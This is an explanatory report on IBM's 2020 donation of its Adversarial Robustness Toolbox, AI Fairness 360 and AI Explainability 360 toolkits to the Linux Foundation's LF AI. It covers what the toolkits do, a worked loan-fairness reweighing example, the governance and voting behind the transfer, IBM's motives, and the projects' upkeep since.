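# IBM's 2020 donation of its fairness, robustness and explainability toolkits to the Linux Foundation

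## The three toolkits and the foundation that received them

In June 2020 IBM announced that it was giving three free software toolkits to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's branch for artificial-intelligence projects. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported the news on 29 June. According to the IBM executives Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, LF AI's Technical Advisory Council, which decides what projects the foundation hosts, had voted on 18 June to accept them.

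The toolkits are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and AI Explainability 360 (AIX360). All three are collections of Python code for people who build machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases how to judge new ones. IBM released ART in April 2018, AIF360 in September 2018 and AIX360 on 8 August 2019, according to TechCentral.ie's *IBM Trusted AI toolkits for Python combat AI bias* (2019).

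### Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

A model can be right about nearly every ordinary input and still fail on one that somebody has altered on purpose. ART lets developers measure how easily that happens and test remedies. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the library. Eleven of the paper's twelve authors worked at IBM Research in Ireland and the United States, and the twelfth, from the University of Lyon, had contributed as an intern at IBM Research. IBM released ART under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

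IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* sorts the dangers into four threats:

- Evasion means changing the input. Somebody alters a medical scan too slightly for a doctor to notice, and the model assigns it to the wrong class.
- Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Somebody plants a faint pattern among the training pictures, and the finished model misbehaves whenever that pattern turns up.
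- Extraction means stealing a model by querying it. A competitor puts questions to a paid service and uses the answers to build a copy.
- Inference means learning about private training data. An outsider works out that a particular patient's record was in the data behind a hospital's model.

ART contains attacks as well as defences, because developers need to attack a defence to know whether it works. Some defences harden the model, for instance by training it on altered examples or by cleaning the input first. Others check for suspicious inputs while the model is running. The library also has robustness metrics, which typically measure how much an input must change before the model produces a wrong answer.

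The first version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covered little beyond evasion attacks on image classifiers. According to IBM's chronology in LF AI's slides *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (2020), the toolbox added poisoning in August 2018, extraction in January 2020 and inference, the last of the four threats, in June 2020, the month IBM announced the donation. By then it worked with nine machine-learning libraries, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. After the move, LF AI counted 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

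### AI Fairness 360

AIF360 measures whether a dataset or model favours one group of people over another, and provides ways to reduce the difference. Eighteen researchers at IBM's laboratories in New York State, New Delhi and Bangalore wrote the founding paper, *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). They released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes the work as a summer project. IBM named only one of the ten papers behind the first set of metrics and algorithms as its own.

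The fairness toolkit's first release had 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. IBM counted eleven algorithms in the October 2020 slides, while LF AI listed ten, along with over seventy metrics, on its project page. Some of the algorithms change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some adjust the model's answers without changing the model. A company that has bought a model and cannot see inside it can use only the last kind.

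A small example shows what the metrics measure. Suppose a bank has decided on 200 loan applications, approving 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The user tells AIF360 that sex is the attribute to check, that men are the advantaged group and that approval is the favourable outcome. The disparate impact ratio is the women's approval rate divided by the men's:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

Equal rates would give 1. The statistical parity difference subtracts one rate from the other:

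0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18

Here equal rates would give 0. Neither figure accounts for who would have repaid the loan. Another metric in the toolkit, the equal opportunity difference, can compare approval rates among only the applicants who repaid. The metrics can disagree, and Bellamy and colleagues point to earlier research proving that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the user has to choose between them.

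Suppose now that the bank wants to train a model on these 200 decisions without passing on the gap. One of the algorithms in AIF360 is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out in full. It leaves every decision in the data as it was and changes how much each one counts in training. The weight of a case is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

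The numerator is the share of cases that would fall into a combination, such as "woman, approved", if sex and outcome were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually falls into it. Half the applicants are women and the bank approved 102 of the 200, or 51%, so the expected share of approved women is 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255. Their actual share is 42 out of 200, or 0.21, so the ratio is 0.255 / 0.21, or about 1.214.

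| | Cases | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved women | 42 | 0.255 | 0.21 | 1.214 | 51 |
| Refused women | 58 | 0.245 | 0.29 | 0.845 | 49 |
| Approved men | 60 | 0.255 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 51 |
| Refused men | 40 | 0.245 | 0.20 | 1.225 | 49 |

After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 51%, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the difference is 0. AIF360's source code does the same calculation with counts instead of shares. The weight for approved women is then 102 × 100 / (200 × 42).

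This balances the training data but does not guarantee that the model's decisions will be balanced. The weights apply only to the 200 old cases. For a new applicant, the model has only her income, debts, credit history and whatever else is on the form. Suppose it learns to approve everyone with more than five years of credit history. If 70 of the next 100 men and 50 of the next 100 women meet that condition, it will approve 70% of the men and 50% of the women, however carefully the training data was weighted.

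Kamiran and Calders wrote only that a model trained on balanced data is "likely" to discriminate less, and they tested their methods on data they had not adjusted. In one test on census records, a decision tree predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. Trained on the raw data, it predicted the higher income for men more often than for women, by 16.48 percentage points. Deleting the column for sex did not help (the gap was 16.65 points), since other columns carry much of the same information. A method similar to reweighing duplicates some cases and drops others. It cut the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

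Bellamy and colleagues ran their own comparison on three standard datasets, splitting each at random 25 times and measuring the results on the held-out part. On the census data, reweighing made the predictions noticeably fairer with little loss of accuracy. The results varied much more on a German credit dataset of only 1,000 records, which matters to a small lender with few past decisions.

### AI Explainability 360

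The same bank may also have to explain its model's decisions, and AIX360 provides methods for doing so. Twenty IBM researchers wrote the first paper on it, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), and ten of them had also co-written the AIF360 paper. AIX360 is also released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The first release of the explainability toolkit had eight explanation methods, all from IBM Research. The second added LIME and SHAP, two popular methods from outside the company. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten methods that the toolkit had in the month of the donation.

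| Method | What it gives the user |
|---|---|
| ProtoDash | A few typical examples that sum up a dataset, or past cases that resemble a given one |
| Disentangled Inferred Prior Variational Autoencoder (DIP-VAE) | Broad features of a set of images, which a person may be able to recognise |
| Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG) | A model that consists of a few and/or rules |
| Generalized Linear Rule Models (GLRM) | A model that adds up weighted rules |
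| Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) | A decision together with a reason, learned from reasons that people gave for earlier cases |
| Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) | The least that was enough for a decision, and what had to be absent |
| CEM with Monotonic Attribute Functions (CEM-MAF) | The same for complex images, in terms a person would use |
| ProfWeight | A simple model, improved with the help of an accurate but opaque one |
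| LIME | A simple formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case |
| SHAP | The importance of each feature to a prediction |

The toolkit also has two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity, for checking the accuracy and consistency of explanations that rank the features behind a single decision.

The explainability toolkit has ten methods because people need to know different things about a model. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an online demonstration of this that IBM built around a loan application. A refused applicant wants to know why, and what to change before applying again. CEM looks for the few features that would have changed that one decision. A loan officer deciding whether to trust the model's recommendation about a customer can use ProtoDash, which finds similar people in the bank's records. For a customer named Robert,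 it finds three earlier borrowers, all of whom defaulted. The closest has a similarity score of 0.690 out of 1 and the other two only about 0.11, so the officer can also see how weak the comparison is. A data scientist checking the whole model before the bank uses it needs its general rules, which GLRM provides. Those rules would be of little use to the applicant, who would still have to work out which of them had counted against him.

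### LF AI and its Trusted AI Committee

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit consortium that originally centered on the Linux operating system and now supports many other open-source projects. LF AI was its umbrella for artificial intelligence projects, and was renamed LF AI & Data in late 2020. Member companies fund LF AI through annual dues based on their membership level. In return, LF AI gives its projects a home that no member owns, along with practical help, which its executive director, Ibrahim Haddad, listed in TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation* as IT infrastructure, creative work, events and marketing.

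IBM joined LF AI as a General Member on 21 August 2019, thirteen days after releasing AIX360. It had already worked with the foundation informally. LF AI (2019) announced the membership at a conference in San Diego. In the same announcement, AT&T, Amdocs, Tencent and Tech Mahindra, which were already involved in LF AI, welcomed IBM, and several of them singled out its work on ethics.

The Trusted AI Committee followed within two months. LF AI & Data's notes of the committee's calls go back to 17 October 2019, and LF AI's *Can We Trust AI?* (2019) introduced it to the public on 29 October. According to an early LF AI & Data planning page, which still uses the name "Ethics Committee", the members planned to work on policies, guidelines, tools and examples of industry use. They also planned to invite existing open-source projects on trusted AI to join the foundation, create a badge or certificate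 for projects that met the committee's guidelines, and write a document to settle the vocabulary. One working group took on principles and another use cases.

Seven companies took part at the start: AT&T, Amdocs, Ericsson, IBM, Orange, Tech Mahindra and Tencent. The three chairs came from IBM (Animesh Singh, for North America), Orange and Tencent, and three of the nine other people listed were also from IBM. The planning page divides trusted AI into fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage, which means a record of where data and models come from. Under "Projects" it lists only IBM's three toolkits, with links to IBM's own GitHub pages. IBM thus helped set up the committee that would recruit projects like its own, though the Technical Advisory Council decided whether to accept them.

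### Open source and open governance

From the day IBM released each toolkit, anyone could download it, change it and build it into a product, so the donation did not give anyone new access to the code. Outsiders could also offer improvements. Bellamy and colleagues report that, within days of AIF360's release, a researcher in the field submitted his group's algorithm for inclusion.

An open-source licence lets an outsider submit changes, but a maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, has to approve them, and whoever owns the project's account can decide who the maintainers are. TechTarget noted that a company can publish its code and still limit who works on it, its direction and its pace of development. An outsider who objects may copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking, but the copy starts without the original's name, website and users.

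Open governance is meant to remove that advantage. No single company owns the project's name and accounts or decides alone what enters the code. TechTarget wrote that IBM was conceding control of the toolkits to LF AI, whose model ends control by one vendor "in theory". The qualification is fair, because names and accounts are much easier to transfer than the work of maintaining code. LF AI (2020) reported on 22 September that the legal formalities were complete and that the projects had new logos, websites and GitHub addresses. When the Technical Advisory Council heard presentations on the three toolkits that October, all the named presenters were from IBM Research.

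## What the documents say about the transfer and IBM's reasons

### Why the dates differ

Accounts date the donation to June, July or September 2020 because it happened in stages. The Technical Advisory Council voted on 18 June. The LF AI Foundation's log of the council's meetings lists a single agenda item for the proposal and vote on all three toolkits. The same call, normally an hour long, also included a talk by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

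IBM announced the donation on 29 June, while the transfer was still under way. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic wrote that IBM and LF AI had yet to "formalize the charter and governance and IT logistics". Haddad told TechTarget that this would take a few weeks. LF AI announced that everything was in place on 22 September, twelve weeks after IBM's announcement.

The July date comes from ART's website, where the Linux Foundation says IBM moved the toolbox to LF AI that month. ART's code most likely moved to a new GitHub address in July, before the paperwork, but the website has only the month and no explanation.

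The council approved the toolkits eleven days before IBM announced anything. LF AI's September notice can mislead on this point because it places the approval after "IBM's donation", as if IBM had given the toolkits away and then waited for an answer.

### The terms

The entry rules in force that June were in a hosting guide that the LF AI Foundation published in 2019. A project had to meet five conditions to start at the incubation stage:

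- It needed a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 both qualify.
- A member of LF AI had to support it. IBM was a member, and the rule did not call for a second company.
- It had to fit LF AI's mission.
- Its owner had to allow neutral ownership of assets such as the trademark, the domain and the GitHub account.
- Its governance had to let anyone take part in the technical community, whether or not they supported the project financially.

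The conditions on ownership and governance were the only ones that required IBM to give anything up. LF AI did not require outside contributors for entry, and it wanted maintainers from at least two organisations only when a project applied to graduate. Three toolkits run entirely by IBM employees could therefore meet every entry condition.

LF AI & Data drafted a stricter version of these rules in November 2020. A project would enter incubation only if at least two organisations were actively contributing to it and both the council and the Governing Board approved. Its founders would also sign a Project Contribution Agreement, handing over the project's trademarks and accounts. IBM may have signed something similar that summer, but the draft was written after its toolkits had joined, so it isn't evidence that IBM did.

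The donation gave the foundation the toolkits' names and moved their code from IBM's GitHub account to a new one called Trusted-AI. *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2018), LF AI's founding charter, requires owners to transfer a project's trademarks to LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company that lets others use them under a published policy. IBM's researchers presented the toolkits to the council in October. Their slides, circulated by the LF AI Foundation (2020), listed the new addresses for the code, but the interactive demonstrations were still on IBM's cloud service.

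The open licences had never given outsiders the right to use the toolkits' names. Apache 2.0 expressly withholds permission to use the licensor's trademarks. A consultancy could build a service on AIF360's code without permission, but it might have needed IBM's consent to sell that service as "AI Fairness 360". After the transfer it would have to follow the foundation's trademark policy instead, which IBM's competitors can accept more easily.

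Copyright in the toolkits probably did not change hands. The founding charter has no clause on copyright, and LF AI's hosting guide does not include it among the assets. Neither IBM nor LF AI announced an assignment of copyright or a change of licence. The ART presentation in October closed with a credit to "The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) Authors 2020", although IBM claimed copyright in the slides. A collective credit would make sense if IBM and the outside contributors had each kept the rights in what they wrote, but a closing slide is weak evidence. The uncertainty matters little to users, since both licences let them keep using and changing the versions they already have.

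Neither the agreements between IBM and the foundation nor the toolkits' technical charters appear to be public. LF AI's September notice refers to the agreements only as "legal formalities". The technical charters matter more here because LF AI's founding charter leaves each project's governance to the project's own charter, so they would show how much say IBM kept over the code. On the AIF360 website, the Linux Foundation lists a mailing list for technical governance called "trusted-ai-360-tsc". "TSC" usually stands for "technical steering committee", so the name is a small clue that one committee was to cover all three toolkits. LF AI's notice does not name the committee's members.

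### Who decided

Only Premier Members, the companies in the highest membership tier, and graduated projects had votes on the council, and each appointed one representative. IBM was still a General Member in June, which entitled it to send an observer.

The lists of voters from before and after the decision support this. The table draws on the LF AI Foundation's May and July meeting slides, both titled *Technical Advisory Council Meeting* (2020), and its September minutes (2020).

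| Meeting in 2020 | Votes on the council | IBM's own representative | Representative of the ONNX project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 13 | None | Jim Spohrer, of IBM |
| 16 July | 12 | None | Jim Spohrer, of IBM |
| 10 September | 14 | Susan Malaika | Jim Spohrer, of IBM |

IBM got its own seat on the Governing Board by paying for Premier membership, a higher tier. The LF AI Foundation announced the upgrade in a post that LF AI & Data dates to 20 August, two months after the vote. Premier membership also gave IBM a vote on every committee.

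One IBM employee, Jim Spohrer, did have a vote in June. He directed the IBM Research group that looked after the company's open-source AI work with developers. On the council he represented ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks. He was also the council's new chair, as the LF AI Foundation (2020) had announced on 20 May, so he set the agenda and presided.

LF AI & Data's register of proposals lists Animesh Singh, IBM's co-chair of the Trusted AI Committee, as a proposer of each toolkit, along with Mathieu Sinn and Michael Hind, also from IBM. It lists Singh as the technical lead of each. IBM employees thus proposed the projects, helped lead the committee that looked for them, and chaired the council that accepted them.

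Much of this is ordinary for a donor. The people who wrote a piece of software are usually the ones who can describe it in a proposal and lead it in its first months. Other companies on the council had also proposed their own code, with less separation between proposers and voters. According to the register, Jun Gu proposed Milvus, a database developed at Zilliz, and Daxiang Dong proposed Elastic Deep Learning, from Baidu. Both men were their companies' voting representatives by May 2020, whereas none of IBM's three proposers had a vote. Spohrer's position was not unusual either. In May, AT&T and Tencent each had one employee voting on behalf of the company and another on behalf of a graduated project. By July one Tencent employee, Bruce Tao, held two votes.

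Other companies were also giving code away at the time. TechTarget noted that Databricks had donated MLflow, its machine-learning tool, to the Linux Foundation a week before IBM's announcement.

LF AI's founding charter has no clause requiring representatives to step aside when their employer's project comes up. Half the voters made a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting was enough to approve a proposal. With 12 or 13 voters on the council, the quorum was six or seven, so four votes could have admitted all three toolkits. Neither IBM's announcement nor LF AI's notice reports the vote count or whether Spohrer voted. The council's minutes for 10 September record that Travis Addair, the representative of the Horovod project, abstained on a proposal called SOAJS. The council also kept minutes and a recording of the June meeting, so Spohrer's vote may well be on record. According to the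 minutes of the LF AI Foundation (2020) for 30 July, the council approved the June minutes without comments, questions or corrections.

Even if Spohrer voted, he had one vote among a dozen or so, and the other companies could have outvoted him. There is more reason to doubt that the council tested proposals at all. Between September 2019 and May 2020 it voted on seven other incubation projects, from ZTE's Adlik to Ludwig, a toolbox for training models. The register shows that each was accepted on the day of the meeting. The council may have screened out weak candidates before a vote, since several projects gave guest presentations and went no further. But all seven projects that reached a vote passed, as did IBM's three.

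Under LF AI's 2019 guide, each incubating project would get a sponsor from the council to recommend good governance practice. In the register, the sponsor is still listed as "tbd" for all three toolkits. The same is true of every other project, so LF AI may simply have neglected to update the column, but nothing in the register shows that anyone outside IBM took on the job.

IBM's formal influence grew over the summer. Its employees Malaika and Spohrer held two of the council's 14 seats. The chair of the council also sits on the Governing Board, so with its new Premier seat IBM could have two people there, the most the charter allows any company. According to the LF AI Foundation, Malaika and Spohrer were also both members of the Trusted AI Committee. IBM was already a Platinum Member of the parent Linux Foundation, as the LF AI Foundation (2019) noted when IBM joined. IBM had no majority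 on any of these bodies, but it helped to fund and run the neutral party that received the toolkits. Outsiders had to rely on the other members to speak up if IBM's interests diverged from the projects'.

### The reasons IBM gave

In IBM's announcement, Moore and colleagues said the donation was meant to further responsible AI and to let "the larger community" help create the tools under the Linux Foundation's governance. As an example of joint work, they said the Trusted AI Committee was trying to build the toolkits into Apache NiFi, which automates the flow of data, and Kubeflow Pipelines, which automates the steps of machine learning, so that companies could check for bias as part of their normal process.

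Singh gave TechTarget a more specific reason, saying that IBM wanted the projects in a neutral space with "no IP or trademark concerns for end practitioners". He did not say what these concerns were. The transfer would have resolved the trademark concerns, since the foundation's policy replaced the need for IBM's consent. It is harder to see what changed for other intellectual property, because the code kept its licences and neither IBM nor the foundation announced any new promise about patents.

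LF AI had its own reasons for accepting the toolkits. Haddad told TechTarget that they would be a "major boost" and would help LF AI establish itself in fairness, explainability and adversarial AI. In the September notice, he said that the Trusted AI Committee, which had spent a year defining principles, now had code for putting them into practice. The June vote may have been quick partly because both sides stood to gain from a quick acceptance.

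Moore and colleagues also conceded that "technology is only one part of the equation". They wrote that developers have to look at who uses an AI system, how, and with what effect on communities. They added that social science, policy and legislation matter as much as the software, and invited people from those fields to contribute. This was a fair admission for a company giving away software, but the terms of the transfer did little to reflect it. A sociologist or a tenants' group could join the discussions and send in suggestions, but only graduated projects and companies that paid for the top tier had votes on the council.

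### IBM's other interests

IBM also had a product to sell, Watson OpenScale, which monitored AI models in use. Todd Moore and two colleagues wrote that building their bias algorithms into OpenScale had made IBM "the first vendor to address AI bias in a real product", and described AIF360 as the culmination of that work. Moore mentioned OpenScale again in LF AI's September notice, in the same sentence as the fairness toolkit. When IBM joined LF AI in 2019, the foundation wrote that IBM's data and AI products were built on open source and strengthened by the pace of community development.

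IBM and LF AI therefore documented the commercial link in their own published statements. If a university group contributed a better method to AIF360, IBM or any of its competitors could put it into a paid service. It is a plausible inference that IBM donated the toolkits to help sell OpenScale, but IBM already had most of the benefit of outside contributions while it owned the projects. The donation could also attract contributors who had been unwilling to work on a project that IBM controlled.

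AI Business pointed out that the donation came weeks after IBM had said it would stop developing general-purpose facial recognition, amid growing awareness of bias in such systems. IBM did not answer the outlet's question about what "general-purpose" meant. The timing suggests that IBM may also have wanted good publicity about fairness as it left a controversial business. Singh came close to making the connection when he told TechTarget that "recent events across the globe" had affirmed the decision. He did not name the events, which in June 2020 could have been the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the pandemic, or both.

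Singh also said that IBM had already been planning the move. The LF AI Foundation's early planning page for the Trusted AI Committee lists IBM's three toolkits, which gives this some support. The events of that spring may explain why IBM acted in June and how it presented the donation, but the idea probably did not come from them.

The other pressure AI Business mentioned was regulation, and some evidence for it comes from IBM's own researchers. In his October presentation to the council, Kush Varshney of IBM Research said that brand reputation, increased regulation and a focus on social justice were making fairness a priority. He was speaking four months after the vote about why companies in general cared about fairness, and did not offer these as IBM's reasons for the donation. Still, IBM was one of those companies, so it is reasonable to infer that the same pressures acted on it.

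At the same meeting, Michael Hind presented AIX360 and reported that a US regulator was using the toolkit to learn about explainability and to guide regulation. He did not name the regulator, and he put the caveat "We only know what we hear" above his list of examples. If he was right, officials were forming their idea of what an explanation should be partly from a toolkit made up mostly of IBM's own methods. That would have helped IBM a good deal, since it sold explanations of AI decisions, and officials might more readily rely on a toolkit that carried a foundation's name. IBM did not mention this advantage in its announcement, so it is only a guess that it was a motive for the donation.

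## What the project records show about maintenance and use since 2020

More than six years after the council's vote, the three toolkits are in very different condition. ART graduated in 2022 and had regular releases until 2025. AIF360 has had no release since April 2024, and AIX360's last recorded release was in 2023.

The table combines figures that the foundation and several websites collected at different times, mostly from GitHub. A commit is one recorded change to the code, and a star works like a bookmark.

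| | ART | AIF360 | AIX360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at LF AI & Data | Graduated (February 2022) | Incubation (October 2024) | Incubation (October 2024) |
| Latest release | 1.20.1, out by September 2025 (still the latest in June 2026) | 0.6.1, 8 April 2024 (still the latest in October 2026) | 0.3.0, out by July 2023 (still the latest in October 2024) |
| Recent commits | No count, but a weak pace of development (October 2026) | 2 in the year to about June 2025; last update to the code 13 November 2025 | No count; last commit in early 2026 |
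| Active maintainers | 3, employers not given (October 2026) | No count | No count |
| Project contact | Beat Buesser, IBM (September 2023) | Samuel Hoffman, IBM (September 2023) | Vijay Arya, IBM (September 2023) |
| Stars | 1,800 (October 2020); 6,010 (June 2026) | 2,100 (September 2023); 2,723 (December 2025) | 1,400 (September 2023); 1,810 (May 2026) |
| Forks | 1,197 (March 2025) | 897 (December 2025) | 309 (October 2024) |
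| Contributors | 710 from 67 organisations (March 2026) | 389 from 48 organisations (March 2026) | 139 from 21 organisations (March 2026) |

Slides that LF AI & Data (2023) prepared for a council meeting list three contacts for the toolkits. All three worked for IBM, three years after it donated the toolkits. An undated LF AI & Data contact list has only Vijay Arya's name for all the toolkits.

The contributor counts come from the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data*, which lists 389 contributors for AIF360. The *aif360* entry in ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source software, lists only 72 people with commits, so the Linux Foundation's counts must include people who never wrote any code.

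### ART after graduation

On 13 January 2022 the council reviewed ART's application to graduate, according to LF AI & Data's meeting log. The foundation's register dates the graduation to 15 February. In the announcement, LF AI & Data cited thriving adoption, steady contributions from several organisations, and open governance that the project had documented and put into practice. ART had also earned a Best Practices Badge from OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation body for software security. The foundation's figures from December 2021 were 343 contributors on GitHub, 2,800 stars and 775 forks.

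Haddad called ART "a great example of a project that grew significantly" at the foundation, but most of that growth looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. ART had about 1,800 stars in October 2020, or 60 a month since its release, according to IBM's slides in LF AI & Data's *October 8, 2020 LF AI TAC Deck* (2020). It gained about 70 a month between then and December 2021. By June 2026, releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listed 6,010 stars, a gain of about 60 a month since graduation. The small rise in between could be due to the foundation's publicity or to growing interest in AI security.

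To graduate, ART had to show that it was more than an IBM project. Graduation gave it a vote on the council, and Beat Buesser of IBM Research, who led the project, became its representative. IBM also had its own seat, one of 19 voting seats listed on the council's page from January 2022.

Development continued with ART 1.20.0, released in mid-2025, which added a new robustness score and support for newer object-detection models, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. It also dropped support for two ageing frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet. Version 1.20.1 followed within a few months and was still the latest in June 2026.

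In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's dashboard rated ART's health "fair", with a score of 43 out of 65. Slow development lowered the score, which excludes security because the dashboard had no data on it. ART had three active maintainers, and the median response time was 30 days. The dashboard also lists contributors from 126 organisations, almost twice the 67 listed on the same platform in March. Seven months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two figures probably reflect different counting methods.

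Three maintainers are not many for a security library. In June 2026, releasealert.dev listed three flaws in ART versions up to 1.20.1, each with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. All three are in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, which IBM cited in its 2020 announcement as an example of joint work. They probably pose little risk to people who run ART without Kubeflow. The maintainers may have fixed the code on GitHub without releasing a new version, but anyone who installed the latest release that month would have received the flawed component.

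### The toolkits that stayed in incubation

LF AI & Data's register lists an "18-months incubation milestone" of 18 December 2021 for AIF360 and AIX360 but records no result. The council held an annual review of all three toolkits in January 2022. AIF360 and AIX360 were still in incubation when LF AI & Data stopped maintaining the register on 17 October 2024.

Staying in incubation that long was common. According to the register, only Milvus had graduated by then out of the seven other projects that the council admitted to incubation between September 2019 and May 2020. The register may have been out of date in places, since it still listed Flyte as incubating although the council had heard Flyte's graduation proposal in December 2021.

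AIF360 and AIX360 are most likely still in the incubation stage. In July 2025, LF AI & Data's *AI Explainability 360 Home* had the label "incubation", but nobody had edited the page for about four years. The Linux Foundation's March 2026 list is better evidence that both projects still exist officially, since it marks several others as archived but not these two.

A project's stage affects who oversees its code. LF AI & Data's checklist for new projects requires a technical steering committee (TSC) only for graduated projects and recommends one for the rest. The Trusted AI Committee had "Setting up Trusted AI TSC" on its agenda for 1 October 2020. Whether or not it set one up, the foundation's rules did not require one for AIF360 or AIX360.

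Development of AIF360 has slowed sharply since the donation. piwheels' *aif360* lists seven versions released in the 21 months before the donation and four in the six years after it, the last two six weeks apart in February and April 2024. The April version was still the latest on 3 October 2026 on PyPI's *aif360 0.6.1*, the page from which most users install the toolkit. Software usually changes less as it matures, so some slowing was to be expected, but ecosyste.ms lists only two commits in the year to about June 2025, and 210 open issues. The code was updated on 13 November 2025, according to Good First Issue's page *Trusted-AI/AIF360*, but the PyPI version does not include that change.

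Samuel Hoffman made 160 of the toolkit's 358 commits, and three other people who worked on it at IBM (Prasanna Sattigeri, Animesh Singh and Michael Hind) made another 65. Together, the four made 63% of the commits. These totals include commits from before the donation, so they don't measure how the work has been divided since. New people also contributed after the donation, with LF AI & Data reporting 12 first-time committers in the year to September 2023.

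AIX360's content has grown more than its activity. Version 0.3.0 added explanations for time series and a method that finds rules for where two models disagree, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*. A copy of the project's readme at ecosyste.ms shows that the toolkit had 20 methods by October 2024, twice as many as in June 2020. The newest came from a 2024 paper led by Amit Dhurandhar, one of the IBM researchers who created AIX360, so new IBM research was still being added to the toolkit.

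Some of the older methods have become awkward to use. CEM, ProfWeight and SHAP need Python 3.6, which has had no security fixes since December 2021, while most of the others need Python 3.10. According to the readme, a user may be unable to install CEM alongside the rule-based methods. The bank in the loan example would have to maintain two installations, one on an obsolete version of Python, to serve both the refused applicant and the data scientist. SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI*, from 2026, lists the same restriction and rates the project's responsiveness as "inactive", despite a commit early that year.

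The Linux Foundation itself seems to have lost track of AIF360 and AIX360. Its *AI Trust & Ethics Toolkits* (2025), a list of seven projects updated in March 2025, omits both. The list does include ART and Intersectional Fairness, a small project with seven contributors.

### How AIF360 compares with other fairness tools

Most fairness tools fare worse. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) classified 32.2% of the fairness tools they found as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. "Active" meant at least one commit in the past six months. They took tools from an existing catalogue and used search terms from it to find more on GitHub. To sort the tools by their record of commits, issues and proposed changes, they trained a classifier on 1,003 other projects that earlier researchers had labelled with the same three categories.

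The paper's totals are inconsistent. The abstract gives 50 projects, other passages give 61 or 62, and a statistical test compares 20 active projects with 36 inactive ones. The percentages fit a total of 59, split into 19, 37 and 3. About a third of the projects were active on any of these counts, but the percentages are not reliable to the decimal place.

AIF360 had 838 forks, compared with 418 for Fairlearn and 361 for Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. Forks are a sign of interest but a poor guide to maintenance, because active projects did not have significantly more of them than inactive ones (p = 0.08). Active projects did clearly have more contributors and more accepted changes.

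Mim and colleagues appear to have classed AIF360 as active, since their discussion of active projects names it as one that resolved bug reports relatively quickly. That speed counts for little, because ecosyste.ms found only two AIF360 issues with the label "bug". The standard of one commit in six months is also low, since a project could meet it with two well-spaced commits a year.

They also found that projects from industry and other non-academic organisations were the most stable. They judged origin by the developers' affiliations and the owner's description, and counted AIF360 as an industry project years after IBM had donated it. That classification is understandable, because the Trusted-AI account on GitHub, which holds the code, lists the foundation's email address but "IBM" as its location, and the official home pages of both AIF360 and AIX360 are on IBM's website.

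Microsoft kept its toolbox, and its developers merged 637 proposed changes in 2022 alone, whereas ecosyste.ms lists 42 for AIF360 in its entire history. The comparison is weak, because the toolbox is a different product and Microsoft may have put more people on it. A proper test would compare AIF360 with a similar toolkit that IBM had kept, but none exists. Without one, neither AIF360's decline nor ART's success can be attributed to the transfer, especially since IBM gave both toolkits to the same foundation on the same terms.

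### Who uses the toolkits

Ecosyste.ms recorded 21,647 downloads of AIF360 from PyPI in one month around September 2025, and Cloudsmith's *aif360* listed 8,384 for a single week in March 2026. These figures are hard to interpret because one company can account for thousands of downloads. Automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild software.

Dependencies are better evidence of use, because each one means a programmer has built the toolkit into other software. ecosyste.ms listed 12 published packages and 99 code repositories that depend on AIF360. It also listed a copy published as "aif360-fork2", which had 51 downloads in the month when the original had 21,647.

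Microsoft is ART's best-documented user. Hyrum Anderson, a principal architect there, said in the graduation announcement that Counterfit, Microsoft's open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems, builds on frameworks like ART. The announcement is promotional, but readers can check his claim against Counterfit's public code.

In the same notice, Animesh Singh listed 14 organisations as ART's "contributors and adopters", including DARPA (the US military's research agency), Intel, General Motors, MITRE and several universities. He did not say which were contributors and which were adopters, or describe what any of them had done. General Motors, for example, might have tested a driving system with ART, or an engineer there might have submitted a correction.

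LF AI & Data reported AIF360 collaborations in 2023 with AutoFair and MAMMOth, two research projects under the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. These are outside partners, but they are researchers rather than banks or employers checking their own decisions. The OECD's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, repeats the installation instructions from the project's readme. The entry helps officials find the toolkit but does not show that any government has used it.

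In 2022, Arya and colleagues, who created AIX360, published a paper on its impact with case studies, statistics and user feedback. The paper is therefore the developers' account of their own success. It presents the toolkit's adoption by LF AI & Data as the highlight of that impact. This adoption meant that the foundation accepted AIX360 as a project, not that it used the toolkit to explain decisions.

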